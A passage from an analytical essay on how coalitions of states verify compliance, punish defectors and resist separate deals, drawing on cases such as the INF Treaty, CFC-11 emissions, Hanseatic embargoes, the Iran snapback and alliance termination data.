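The United States had noticed suspicious Russian activity by 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. It raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, but did not name the missile involved until 2017. Russia denied violating the treaty. Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia kept asking for details to find out how the Americans knew. Unilateral monitoring often has this problem, because evidence that would convince other members may also show the violator what to hide next time. The United States left the treaty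 in August 2019.

More evidence of the 9M729's range came from the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a Ukrainian military source who said that one 9M729 flew more than 1,200 km. Reuters also reviewed images of fragments marked 9M729 from a village over 600 km from Russian territory, and an American specialist found them consistent with the missile. Russia's claim of a range below 500 km is therefore hard to believe, although Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended.

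### CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop making CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. Every country reported that it had, but scientists could discover that this was untrue without inspecting factories, because the gas spreads through the atmosphere. Two monitoring networks measure its concentration at 13 remote sites, and scientists can work out global emissions from how fast the concentration falls.

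The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere should have fallen faster after 2010. Instead the decline slowed, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2013. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded plumes of the gas. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the researchers used weather models to find where the plumes had come from. In 2019 they traced the plumes mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Nature Asia, they concluded that the cause was probably new, unreported production.

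NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the networks, gives these estimates in thousands of tonnes a year.

| | 2008–2012 | Peak years, from 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 | 70 | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7.2 | 15 | 5 |

Eastern China accounts for about 60% of both the rise and the fall, with wide margins of error. Nobody has located the rest, because many regions have no station downwind of them.

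The discovery led to a Chinese crackdown, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. The timing broadly fits, but emissions from eastern China had already begun to fall in 2018, so publicity may not explain the whole decline.

The public report came about five years after the violation began. That was soon enough because the ozone layer changes slowly. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the extra gas will delay the layer's global recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years. But a report that came five years after a breakout began would be far too late to stop it.

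Detection has been less effective against HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas covered by the same treaty. Emissions in 2023 were five times what countries reported, and researchers traced about 40% of them to eastern China, according to Environmental Health News' *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*. EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025) puts the unexplained gap at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, about the same as the year before. This is probably partly because countries must destroy the gas only "to the extent practicable", whereas the ban on making CFC-11 left much less room for argument.

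### Does verification depend on trust?

Sceptics object that verification follows trust rather than creating it, because governments that distrust each other refuse inspections and those that accept them were ready to cooperate anyway. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the technical problems matter.

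The INF negotiations partly support this. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections after concluding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. They might not have reached that conclusion if Mikhail Gorbachev had not been improving relations with the West. Russia apparently began work on a banned missile soon after the inspections ended, which suggests that years of successful inspections don't produce lasting trust.

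A government can want a deal with a rival it doesn't trust. Coe and Vaynman compare failed talks in 1964 on freezing the superpowers' missile forces with similar talks that led to the SALT I agreement of 1972. They attribute the different outcome to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without trusting it or asking permission. Satellites may not explain the whole difference, because the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by then and had less to lose from a limit. Still, the two governments remained adversaries, and it's hard to see how they could have agreed without some way to count each other's missiles.

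So a coalition builder should find out whether each member would accept the limit if it knew the others were keeping it, rather than wait for trust to develop. Better inspections won't help if a member would refuse even then.

### Signs of a weak system

Compliance is harder to check when nobody knows what members had at the start. An inspector can't recognise an extra missile without knowing how many there should be. American teams therefore carried out 114 inspections, by the Federation of American Scientists' count, in the first 60 days of inspections under the INF Treaty to check what the Soviet Union had declared. CFC-11 emissions have no such baseline, because nobody knows exactly how much of the gas is still leaking from old foam and refrigeration equipment. NOAA can therefore say only that emissions in 2019 were between 2,000 and 24,000 tonnes above what they should have been.

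Long delays before inspectors can enter a site are another bad sign, but how long is too long depends on what they are looking for. A half-built battleship would be hard to hide in a week, but laboratory staff could remove evidence in a day. A government may also delay inspectors to protect an unrelated secret, as happened in Iraq. Members should agree in advance how to handle sensitive rooms, so that they can tell a legitimate precaution from a cover-up.

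A system is also weak if nobody has to act on what it finds. The INF Treaty's commission for compliance disputes could only bring the two sides together to talk, and its meetings about Russia's 9M729 missile in 2016 and 2017 settled nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is generally slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The eleven years between the first suspicions about the missile and the American withdrawal fit that complaint, though the Obama administration also thought the treaty was still worth saving. Members can limit such delays by deciding beforehand who will judge the evidence and how soon they must respond, even if they have not agreed on the penalty.

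## Punishing defection and rewarding loyalty

Punishing a member that breaks its promise usually hurts the punishers too. A country that stops trading with a cheat loses export sales, so it would rather leave the punishment to its partners, a problem economists call second-order free-riding.

Suppose one member of an eleven-country coalition gains 25 by defecting. Each of the other ten can ban trade with it, which costs the defector 4 and the punisher 3. Seven bans cost the defector 28, enough to bring it back, and its return is worth 5 to each of the others. If all ten impose the ban, each gains 2 overall. But a country that keeps trading while the other nine impose the ban gains 5, because nine bans are more than enough. Up to three countries can hold back, but nobody has settled which three. If more than three do, the defector still comes out ahead and has no reason to return.

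The coalition could fine any member that keeps trading, but someone has to collect the fine. Members will want to carry out a threat only if doing so does them little harm, benefits them, or spares them a worse penalty. It also helps if the penalty takes effect without members having to decide again.

### Do treaties need penalties at all?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that penalties matter much less than this suggests, because governments generally mean to keep their treaties. Governments negotiate terms that suit them, and their officials then follow the rules by routine, since it would be wasteful to keep recalculating whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes think few breaches are deliberate. The wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack the means to do what it promised, or the required changes may take years. They therefore favour clarifying the rules and helping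 the offender over sanctions, which they regard as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use the name "managerial school" for the view that treaties need little enforcement. They accept that compliance is usually high and penalties are rare, but think that governments mostly sign treaties that ask little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still plays few wrong notes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its performance doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

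They argue that what matters is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If the countries agree to a 5% cut, the threat of a two-period punishment is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. With their numbers, even the threat of a permanent return to the old tariffs can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

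Both schools expect high compliance rates, so those rates can't settle the dispute. Chayes and Chayes treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption that nobody can verify. A better test would compare equally demanding treaties with and without penalties, or follow one treaty as its rules tighten. It also matters who breaks the rules. If incapacity is the main cause, most offenders should be poor or badly organised governments, and they should comply once they get help. If temptation is the main cause, capable governments should break the rules where they gain most, and should stop when the penalty rises.

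Trade is the best example of rules that tightened. Under the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, where only a unanimous vote could stop a winning country from retaliating. Fisheries also suggest that agreements need enforcement, since Downs and colleagues report that many of the worst offenders were rich countries that could have monitored their own fleets.

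Their evidence from the Washington Naval Treaty is less clear. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording. But they also list the battleship *Yamato*, which Japan began building in 1937, after it had left the treaty. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, which the United States justified with a clause allowing extra weight for protection. That looks more like the ambiguity Chayes and Chayes describe.

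The INF Treaty is a hard case for the enforcement school because it eliminated a whole class of missiles without specifying a penalty for violations. Downs and colleagues reply that arms cuts of this period partly reflect the collapse of the Soviet system, but this is a weak answer for a treaty signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A better answer is that either side could have responded to a breach by building missiles again, which was a penalty even though the treaty didn't mention it.

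Both schools cite oil tankers as support. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. A new agreement in 1978 required separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school would stress that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. But a port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because detection and penalties improved together, the case can't show which mattered more.

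Overall, the evidence favours penalties for agreements that ask members to give up a lot. The managerial school is more useful for deciding how to respond to a first breach, because punishment won't help a government that is unable to comply. But excusing every unclear case is also risky. Chayes and Chayes mention that the Soviet Union built radars up to 400 km from its border, although a treaty required them to be on the edge of its territory. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build the next one, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the border.

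### Why a guild had to punish its own members

Medieval merchants had no government that could protect them abroad, yet they sometimes made powerful rulers keep their word. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) explains this with a model of a city that earns tolls from foreign merchants but can also rob them or save money by not protecting them.

This invented example follows their model. If *x* merchants visit a city each year, they bring goods worth 20*x* − 0.1*x*². Trade peaks at 1,000 with 100 merchants, and near that peak one more merchant adds almost nothing. The city takes a 10% toll and spends 6% of the trade's value on protection, which leaves it 40 a year at the peak. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, losing 1 a year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 9 now.

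If the city stops protecting ten of the merchants for a year, it saves 6. If only those ten stay away afterwards, trade falls to 990 and the city loses 0.4 a year, a present value of 3.6, so it gains by abandoning them. If all 100 stay away, it loses 40 a year, a present value of 360, which is far more than it saved.

An embargo is hard to maintain because it makes each merchant who breaks it valuable to the city. When hardly anyone else comes, the city has good reason to treat a visitor well, and the visitor knows it. In this example, the city can credibly promise safety to about 90 merchants, even if each can threaten only to stop coming himself. Once those 90 return, trade is back at 990, and the embargo hurts the city no more than the ten victims could have by staying away on their own.

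The guild therefore had to stop its own members from accepting such offers. Greif's later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, describes how. Guilds often had a monopoly on retail trade in their home town and exemption from its tolls, and they could make these privileges conditional on obedience. Under Flemish rules of 1240, merchants from Ypres or Douai who defied the guild could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others. The rules also punished members who did not enforce this ban, with a fine of five shillings.

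Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, question whether guilds needed this power. They note that merchants usually imposed embargoes only after a city had refused to compensate them. When they add compensation to the model, individual merchants want to observe the embargo without pressure from the guild.

They also show that the result depends heavily on how much the city saves by abandoning a merchant. In the example, the hundredth merchant adds only 0.1 to the value of trade, but leaving him unprotected saves the city 0.6, the average cost of protection. If the city saved only 6% of what he adds, it would gain 0.006 now and lose future income worth 0.036, so his own threat not to return would be enough to protect him. Harbord and von der Fehr note that other historians see the guilds mainly as a way for merchants and rulers to restrict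 trade and share the profits. A guild could have done this and also protected its members, so the existence of monopolies doesn't show which view is right.

### The Hanseatic embargoes

In 1280 the German merchants of the Hansa, a league of trading towns, left Bruges along with most other foreign merchants because of mistreatment and moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg. Bruges agreed to better terms two years later, but it then kept its promises to the Italians and Spaniards and went on mistreating the Germans. Greif argues that this was because the German office in Bruges could control only the merchants who were there, not others in Germany who might come to trade during an embargo.

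The German towns solved this problem over the next few years. In 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship, the towns banned exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the others excluded its merchants from every German trading office abroad. Norway ran short of food and gave in. When the Germans embargoed Bruges again in 1307, they did it without the Italians and Spaniards, and this time Bruges kept the agreement that followed.

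In 1358 the Hansa withdrew from all of Flanders. According to Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the Hanseatic League* (2025), merchants returning home had to show certificates from the ports they had visited to prove they had not been to Flanders. The penalty for a town or merchant that broke the embargo was permanent exclusion from the league. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, as the model predicts, but Cologne refused them. By 1360 Bruges had accepted the Hansa's demands.

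These episodes fit the theory better than they fit Harbord and von der Fehr's alternative, since the towns evidently believed they had to punish embargo-breakers. But the Hansa's embargo on Denmark in the early 1360s failed because merchants from Kampen and other Dutch towns kept selling salt to the Danes. The Hansa could not expel traders who had never belonged to it, and eventually went to war instead.

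The threat of exclusion also deterred members only while membership was worth having, and tighter rules are a poor way to keep members who gain less and less from staying. As Dutch merchants began to offer cheaper goods and shipping, some towns found it more profitable to trade with them than to keep them out. Breslau left the league in 1474, and by 1475 almost a third of the ships docking in Danzig, a leading Hanseatic town, were Dutch. *Networks of the Hanseatic League* adds that the league's growing exclusivity and formality made long-distance trade more expensive from the late fifteenth century.

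### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol threatened countries with similar exclusion. Its members had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members. Later, members also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and stop importing their refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. South Korea, which exported many products containing the chemicals, joined in 1992.

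This threat was easy to believe because members lost little by carrying it out. They were already giving up the chemicals, and keeping out foreign refrigerators that contained them protected their own manufacturers. The Multilateral Fund gave poorer countries another reason to join. Downs and colleagues were unimpressed by the protocol in 1996, citing research suggesting that it mainly recorded cuts countries were ready to make anyway. That may be fair to the early treaty, but it's less convincing for the later phase-out in countries that had planned to expand production.

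The Kyoto Protocol relied on a penalty that a country would in effect impose on itself. A country that exceeded its emissions limit for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, it would have to cut an extra 130 million tonnes. But it could bargain for a looser limit in the next period to offset the extra cuts, postpone them again, or leave.

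Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they had risen well above that level. In December 2011 the government announced that it would withdraw, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on emission credits from abroad. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. The other members had no agreed way to punish Canada for leaving, and a penalty that applies only to members can't deter a breach if they can leave unpunished.

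### Climate clubs and the EU's carbon levy

Nordhaus's 2015 model of a climate club makes it costly to stay outside. Members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. The tariff brings in revenue and can push down the price that foreign exporters receive, so a large member may gain by imposing it, which removes much of the second-order problem of getting members to punish defectors.

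Without a tariff, the model's 15 regions form no stable club that does better than having no agreement. With a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% is enough to bring every region in. At $50, a 5% tariff achieves most of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10% tariff leaves the club well short of full membership. Small tariffs can therefore support moderate restraint, but stricter restraint requires larger penalties, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

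The main weakness of these results is that they depend on outsiders not retaliating with tariffs of their own. A trade war would make punishing them expensive again. A uniform tariff would also probably break existing trade rules, so Nordhaus wants governments to change those rules first.

The European Union's carbon border levy comes closest to a real test, but it is much milder. It covers only a few goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser, and charges importers for the emissions from making them. The EU subtracts any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, which gives that country a reason to collect the money itself. Turkey passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. The levy probably contributed to both decisions, though both countries had other reasons.

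The levy has also caused resentment. India has objected to it, and Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in 2025. It has applied to imports since January 2026, but importers aren't due to start buying the certificates until February 2027, so it's too early to say how much it will change other countries' policies. Even if it works well, it will be weak evidence that a full climate club would work, because a country that exports little steel or cement to Europe loses almost nothing by ignoring the levy.

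### When one member does the punishing

CoCom was a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of military technology to communist countries from about 1950 to 1994. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Each government had to enforce the list of banned exports against its own companies, which meant giving up their sales for the benefit of all members.

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The Japanese export papers described the machines as a simpler type that CoCom allowed. American officials feared the machines would help the Soviet navy make quieter submarines.

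An employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the sale wrote to CoCom about it in 1985. The Japanese government questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied the charge. The government took no further action until the United States pressed the matter. In 1987 Japan banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. The chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. Japan then tightened its export law and increased the penalties. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years and restricted the American government's purchases from Toshiba.

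The United States, which had the largest market and the strongest fear of Soviet submarines, did the enforcing. It played the same role in trade disputes, imposing or threatening retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT between 1974 and 1994, according to Downs and colleagues. A strong member can overcome second-order free-riding because its own stake is large enough to make punishment worthwhile. But American companies that relied on Toshiba's components lobbied against the sanctions, and Congress included exceptions for them. A coalition that depends on one enforcer will also have trouble when that member breaks the rules itself.

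Japan's reforms after the Toshiba case suggest that a government that has neglected enforcement may take it seriously once its companies risk losing a larger market. The case doesn't show how well CoCom worked overall, since the violation was discovered only because of an informant, and only after the machines had arrived. It is also uncertain how much the machines helped, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter, partly through spying, before the machines were installed.

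### The Iran snapback

Punishment can also fail because the members have to agree on it each time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed this problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Normally, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore them. Under what diplomats called the snapback, however, a participant could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning if another permanent member wanted them back.

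Although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran to be complying, the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran lost much of its reward for complying, and from 2019 it exceeded the limits step by step. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but most of the Security Council held that a country that had left the deal could no longer use it.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause against Iran in August 2025, less than two months before it expired. In September the UN Security Council voted down a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and then a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. The UN sanctions returned at the end of the month.

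The clause got around the veto, as its designers intended. But Russia and China called the move invalid and said they wouldn't recognise the restored sanctions, so the clause restored the legal duty to punish without making every country carry it out. The penalty was also all-or-nothing. The Europeans waited six years after the first breaches, partly because using the snapback would have removed their main remaining leverage and might have ended the deal. A smaller automatic penalty in 2019 would have been easier to use, though it might not have persuaded Iran to comply while American sanctions were still in place.

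### How harsh the penalties should be

A severe penalty deters cheating, but it can also keep honest members from joining if they might incur it by mistake. Suppose membership is worth 5 a year to a country, and it could gain 15 by cheating, so a penalty must exceed 15 to deter it. If there is also a 10% chance each year that its partners will punish it for something it didn't do or couldn't help, a penalty of 50 would cancel the whole benefit of joining. Any penalty between 15 and 50 will work. But if the chance of undeserved punishment is 40%, the country will refuse any penalty above 12.5, and no penalty is both acceptable and sufficient. The coalition then needs better evidence or a way to excuse honest failures.

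Governments may also want to keep the option of cheating. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders expect occasional strong pressure from domestic industries, so they prefer trade penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let them give in when the pressure is greatest. One answer is to admit only countries that will rarely need to cheat, provided the coalition can succeed without the others.

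Graduated penalties start small and rise if the breach continues or gets worse. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them in many communities that had managed shared pastures, forests or irrigation systems for generations. They suit situations where breaches are common, most are minor and the cause is often unclear. Punishers are more likely to impose a mild first penalty because it requires little sacrifice from them, and the offender's response helps show whether it meant to cheat. Rising penalties also give a member that has already broken a rule a reason not to go further, which it would lack if the penalty for one banned missile were the same as for a hundred.

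The Montreal Protocol's members took this approach when Russia told them in 1995 that it couldn't meet the deadline for giving up the chemicals. They restricted its exports and arranged foreign money to close its factories, in return for regular reports on its progress. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000. Guilds could be lenient too. When Genoa banned trade with the Persian city of Tabriz in the 1340s, it investigated a merchant who had passed through there, but acquitted him because he had fallen ill and was taking the shortest way home, without any goods to sell.

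Gradual penalties are dangerous when a breakout could be decisive, because warnings and small fines use up the time left to respond. For that risk, members need to agree in advance on a severe response that they can start at once. They can keep milder penalties for late reports and other breaches that can't lead to a breakout.

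## Preventing separate deals and limiting the damage of exits

Penalties can deter a member that is tempted to leave. An adversary can strengthen that temptation by offering the member a deal, reassuring it that it is safe, or frightening it. Political scientists use the term "wedge strategies" for such attempts to divide a coalition or prevent one from forming.

### Why concessions to one member work

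Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the wedge strategies most likely to have large effects use selective accommodation, in which the divider makes concessions to one state so that it can deal with the others separately. In 1939, for example, Hitler secured a pact with Stalin by offering him territory in Poland and the Baltic region. Britain and France wanted an alliance with Stalin that summer but could not match the offer.

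An adversary can break up a coalition without offering every member more than it expects to gain by fighting on. Suppose three countries are fighting an adversary. Each expects to gain 30 if all three fight on and 10 if only two do, but to lose 10 if it fights alone. The adversary can get the first to settle by offering it 31. The second will then settle for 11, and the third will accept peace for nothing. The adversary gives up 42 in total, whereas offering 31 to all three would take 93. A member that expects a partner to settle would also rather take 31 now than 11 later, so suspicion alone can make members rush to settle.

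An ally can raise these prices. If it pays 10 to each country that keeps fighting, the adversary has to offer 41, 21 and 1, or 63 in total.

Rewards work only if the divider can deliver something the target badly wants. Crawford calls this ability reward power. Lee (2022), in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, reports his advice that a would-be divider ask whether it can outbid its rival on the target's main concerns without needing anyone else's permission. Making the target neutral may also be enough. In 1940 Spain stayed out of the Second World War, although it might have won Gibraltar and parts of Morocco with German help. Crawford (2008), in *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41*, points out that the leading theories of alliances can't explain this. One likely reason Spain stayed out is that it needed food and fuel, which the British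 navy could let through or stop. Hitler was also reluctant to promise Spain French territory in Morocco, because he wanted the Vichy French government's cooperation too.

When a rival threatens members of a coalition, it often reminds them why they allied. Lee summarises a study of six recent Chinese and Russian attempts to divide American alliances, which found that rewards were generally more effective than coercion. Chinese pressure on Australia pushed it closer to the United States. The only clear success was Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from its NATO allies, and Turkey still stayed in NATO. One success in six is weak evidence that rewards work better, but it suggests that dividing an alliance is hard.

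Izumikawa objects that states have used coercive wedge strategies often enough to cast doubt on Crawford's preference for rewards. He argues that states trying to split an alliance usually prefer rewards too, but turn to coercion when the target's ties to their enemy gravely threaten them. If so, threats may have a poor record partly because states use them in harder cases. The two methods can also work in sequence. One member of Lee's panel thought the United States had split China from the Soviet Union by first pressuring the alliance and later offering rewards.

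A target may also take the reward and stay in its coalition. *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024) argues that major powers reduce this risk by waiting until a country falls out with its patron. In its data from 1960 to 2010, countries received more aid from their patron's rivals when their foreign policy positions were further from the patron's. A coalition should therefore try to settle a quarrel with a member before the adversary can exploit it.

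An adversary can also use an offer of arms control to divide allies. Crawford and Vu (2021) argue in *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* that such deals can change how much allies fear their adversary and trust one another. An adversary could offer one member of a restraint coalition a private deal to limit weapons, and the other members might then wonder what else the two had agreed to.

### The coalitions against France

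Between 1793 and 1815 Britain gave its allies about £66 million to keep them fighting France. In 1793 Prussia, Austria, Spain and others also promised, at Britain's request, not to make peace without their partners' consent unless France first gave back its conquests.

Prussia was short of money and more interested in taking land in Poland, where Russia and Austria were its rivals, than in fighting France. In April 1794 Britain and the Dutch Republic agreed to pay for 62,400 Prussian troops. Britain paid about £1.2 million, but the Prussians did little against France and sent part of their army to fight a Polish uprising. Britain stopped paying that October, and Prussia soon opened talks with France.

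In the Peace of Basel of April 1795, Prussia let France keep occupying Prussian territory west of the Rhine. France secretly promised Prussia land elsewhere if the occupation became permanent, and in May the two agreed to treat northern Germany as neutral. Prussia was now safe in the west and could concentrate on Poland, where it gained Warsaw later that year.

Yang (2025), in *Reassurance, Resolve and Wedge Strategy*, describes such concessions as sacrifices an aggressor makes to show that its aims are limited. The neutral zone fits this description because France gave up a route for its armies in order to reassure Prussia.

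Spain made peace in July 1795 and was France's ally a year later. Austria held out until 1797, when it gave up Belgium and Lombardy and received most of the Venetian Republic, including Venice. Austria's exit left Britain without a major ally.

The next coalitions did no better. In 1805 Britain offered £1.25 million a year for every 100,000 men its allies fielded. Austria made peace less than four weeks after Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz that December. Prussia had been about to join the war, but Napoleon bought it off with Hanover, which belonged to the British king. In 1806 Prussia learned that Napoleon had offered to return Hanover to Britain. It went to war with him that autumn and lost. Russia changed sides in 1807 after its own defeat.

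British subsidies failed in these cases for different reasons. Prussia took the money in 1794 but did little fighting. Austria had lost its capital and much of its army in 1805, and no likely subsidy could make up for those losses.

### The Treaty of Chaumont

By early 1814 Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria had driven Napoleon out of Germany and invaded France. In February he won several battles and wrote to his father-in-law, the Austrian emperor, seeking a separate peace. The four allies answered in March with the Treaty of Chaumont.

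In the 1814 Treaty of Chaumont, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field against France. Britain would also pay £5 million that year, divided equally among the other three. None could negotiate separately with France or sign a peace or truce without the others' consent. They could post officers with one another's armies to report on operations. If France attacked any of them after the war, each of the others would send 60,000 men, and this promise would last at least twenty years.

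Earlier treaties had also banned separate peace and set payments by the number of troops, but most were between pairs of states. Now all four powers owed the same duties to one another. A power that deserted would also lose the protection of the long guarantee after the war. Because the allied foreign ministers were travelling with the armies, they could settle disputes in days instead of weeks.

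The allies were also winning by then, so Napoleon had less to offer, and after Hanover his offers were hard to trust. He abdicated about a month after the treaty, so we can't tell how well its wartime terms would have survived another allied defeat.

A better test came in 1815. That January, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with the restored French monarchy against Russia and Prussia, in a dispute over Poland and Saxony. Napoleon returned to power in March, found a copy in Paris and sent it to the Russian tsar, who stayed in the coalition anyway. The four powers apparently still feared Napoleon more than one another. They had already renewed their promises from Chaumont, and Britain again provided £5 million.

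### The promises of 1914 and 1942

In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia each promised not to make a separate peace with Germany and its allies. Russia kept this promise through enormous losses and the fall of the tsar in March 1917. The Provisional Government that replaced him launched another offensive that summer, but it failed and left the army close to collapse.

The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, promising peace, and agreed to an armistice within six weeks. They did not consider themselves bound by the tsar's promise not to make a separate peace. In March 1918, at Brest-Litovsk, they gave up Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic provinces, with roughly a third of the old empire's people. They accepted these harsh terms because they had almost no army left and feared losing power at home. A larger penalty for leaving the alliance would probably not have stopped them.

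Germany moved troops west and attacked in France that month. The remaining allies responded by putting the French general Ferdinand Foch in charge of coordinating their armies, and the United States sent troops faster. Romania, which had depended on Russia, made its own peace in May. Coalition members planning for another member's possible exit should therefore ask who else depends on that member, as well as how to replace its forces.

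In January 1942 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 23 other governments made a similar promise, and the three main powers kept it. The wording can't explain why this promise held when the 1914 one didn't. Germany had broken its pact with Stalin only months before, so he had little reason to trust another, and by 1943 the Allies were publicly demanding unconditional surrender. Also, no major ally collapsed after signing. France had made Britain a similar promise in March 1940, but it signed an armistice that June, after the German army had overrun much of the country.

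### What predicts an early end

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) studied 304 two-state alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. In 105 of them, a member broke a major promise or ended the alliance before it was due to expire. Another 75 ended when the partners negotiated new obligations. Together, these were 59% of the alliances.

Leeds and Savun estimated how various factors changed the risk that an alliance still in force would end in a given way. A "violation" in the table includes openly cancelling the alliance early.

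| Factor | Outcome | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has changed by over 10% since signing | Any early end | +88% |
| A member's political institutions have changed substantially | Any early end | +53% |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen by over 30% | Any early end | +62% |
| A member forms a new alliance with an outsider | Any early end | +226% |
| One more of the two members is a democracy | Violation | −55% |
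| One member is a major power and the other is not | Violation | −59% |
| The agreement also covers non-military cooperation | Violation | −62% |
| The agreement requires more peacetime military coordination (one step on a three-level scale) | Violation | +102% |
| The agreement has a specified duration | Renegotiation | +168% |

About 5% of the alliances ended early in an average year, so an 88% increase would raise a typical risk to about 9%. The estimated effect of a new alliance is probably too high, because a state that already wants to leave its old partner may look for a new one. The result for a falling threat is statistically significant only with a cut-off of 30%.

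The finding on military coordination is hard to reconcile with the view that NATO has survived because of its headquarters and joint planning. Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation, but suggest that some ambitious schemes fail before they are fully working, as a planned merger of the Syrian and Libyan forces did in 1980. Allies may also ask for more coordination because they already distrust each other. The same problem affects the other treaty terms, because states that are already friendly may be more willing to add trade or other cooperation to an alliance.

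### Rules for leaving

States are more willing to join a treaty if they know they can leave it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw after three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it judges for itself whether those reasons are good enough.

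North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections. It suspended the decision in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it lifted the suspension and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments disputed this, and the treaty's members have never formally agreed on North Korea's status. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The withdrawal clause thus gave North Korea a legal argument while other governments disagreed about how to respond.

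A notice period is useful if inspections continue until it ends and the other members use the time. Suppose a country needs eight months to build a banned weapon, and its partners need ten months to prepare a response. If it can leave without notice, it finishes two months before they are ready. If it must give three months' notice, its partners can start preparing when it does so. If it waits until the notice expires to start building, it finishes a month after they are ready. But if it has secretly done half the work before giving notice, it needs only four months after the notice expires and finishes three months before they are ready.

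A duty to consult can turn a threat to leave into a negotiation, particularly if talks must begin as soon as a member gives notice. A fixed term gives members a regular occasion to renegotiate before anyone wants to leave. In Leeds and Savun's data, alliances with fixed terms were more likely than others to end in renegotiation but about equally likely to end in violation.

Members can also discourage leaving without forbidding it. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporters should settle these terms before delivery, because a country that has decided to build a bomb is unlikely to agree to return a reactor. A member that leaves should also remain responsible for breaches it committed while it belonged. Otherwise it can avoid the penalties by leaving, as Canada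 did when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol.

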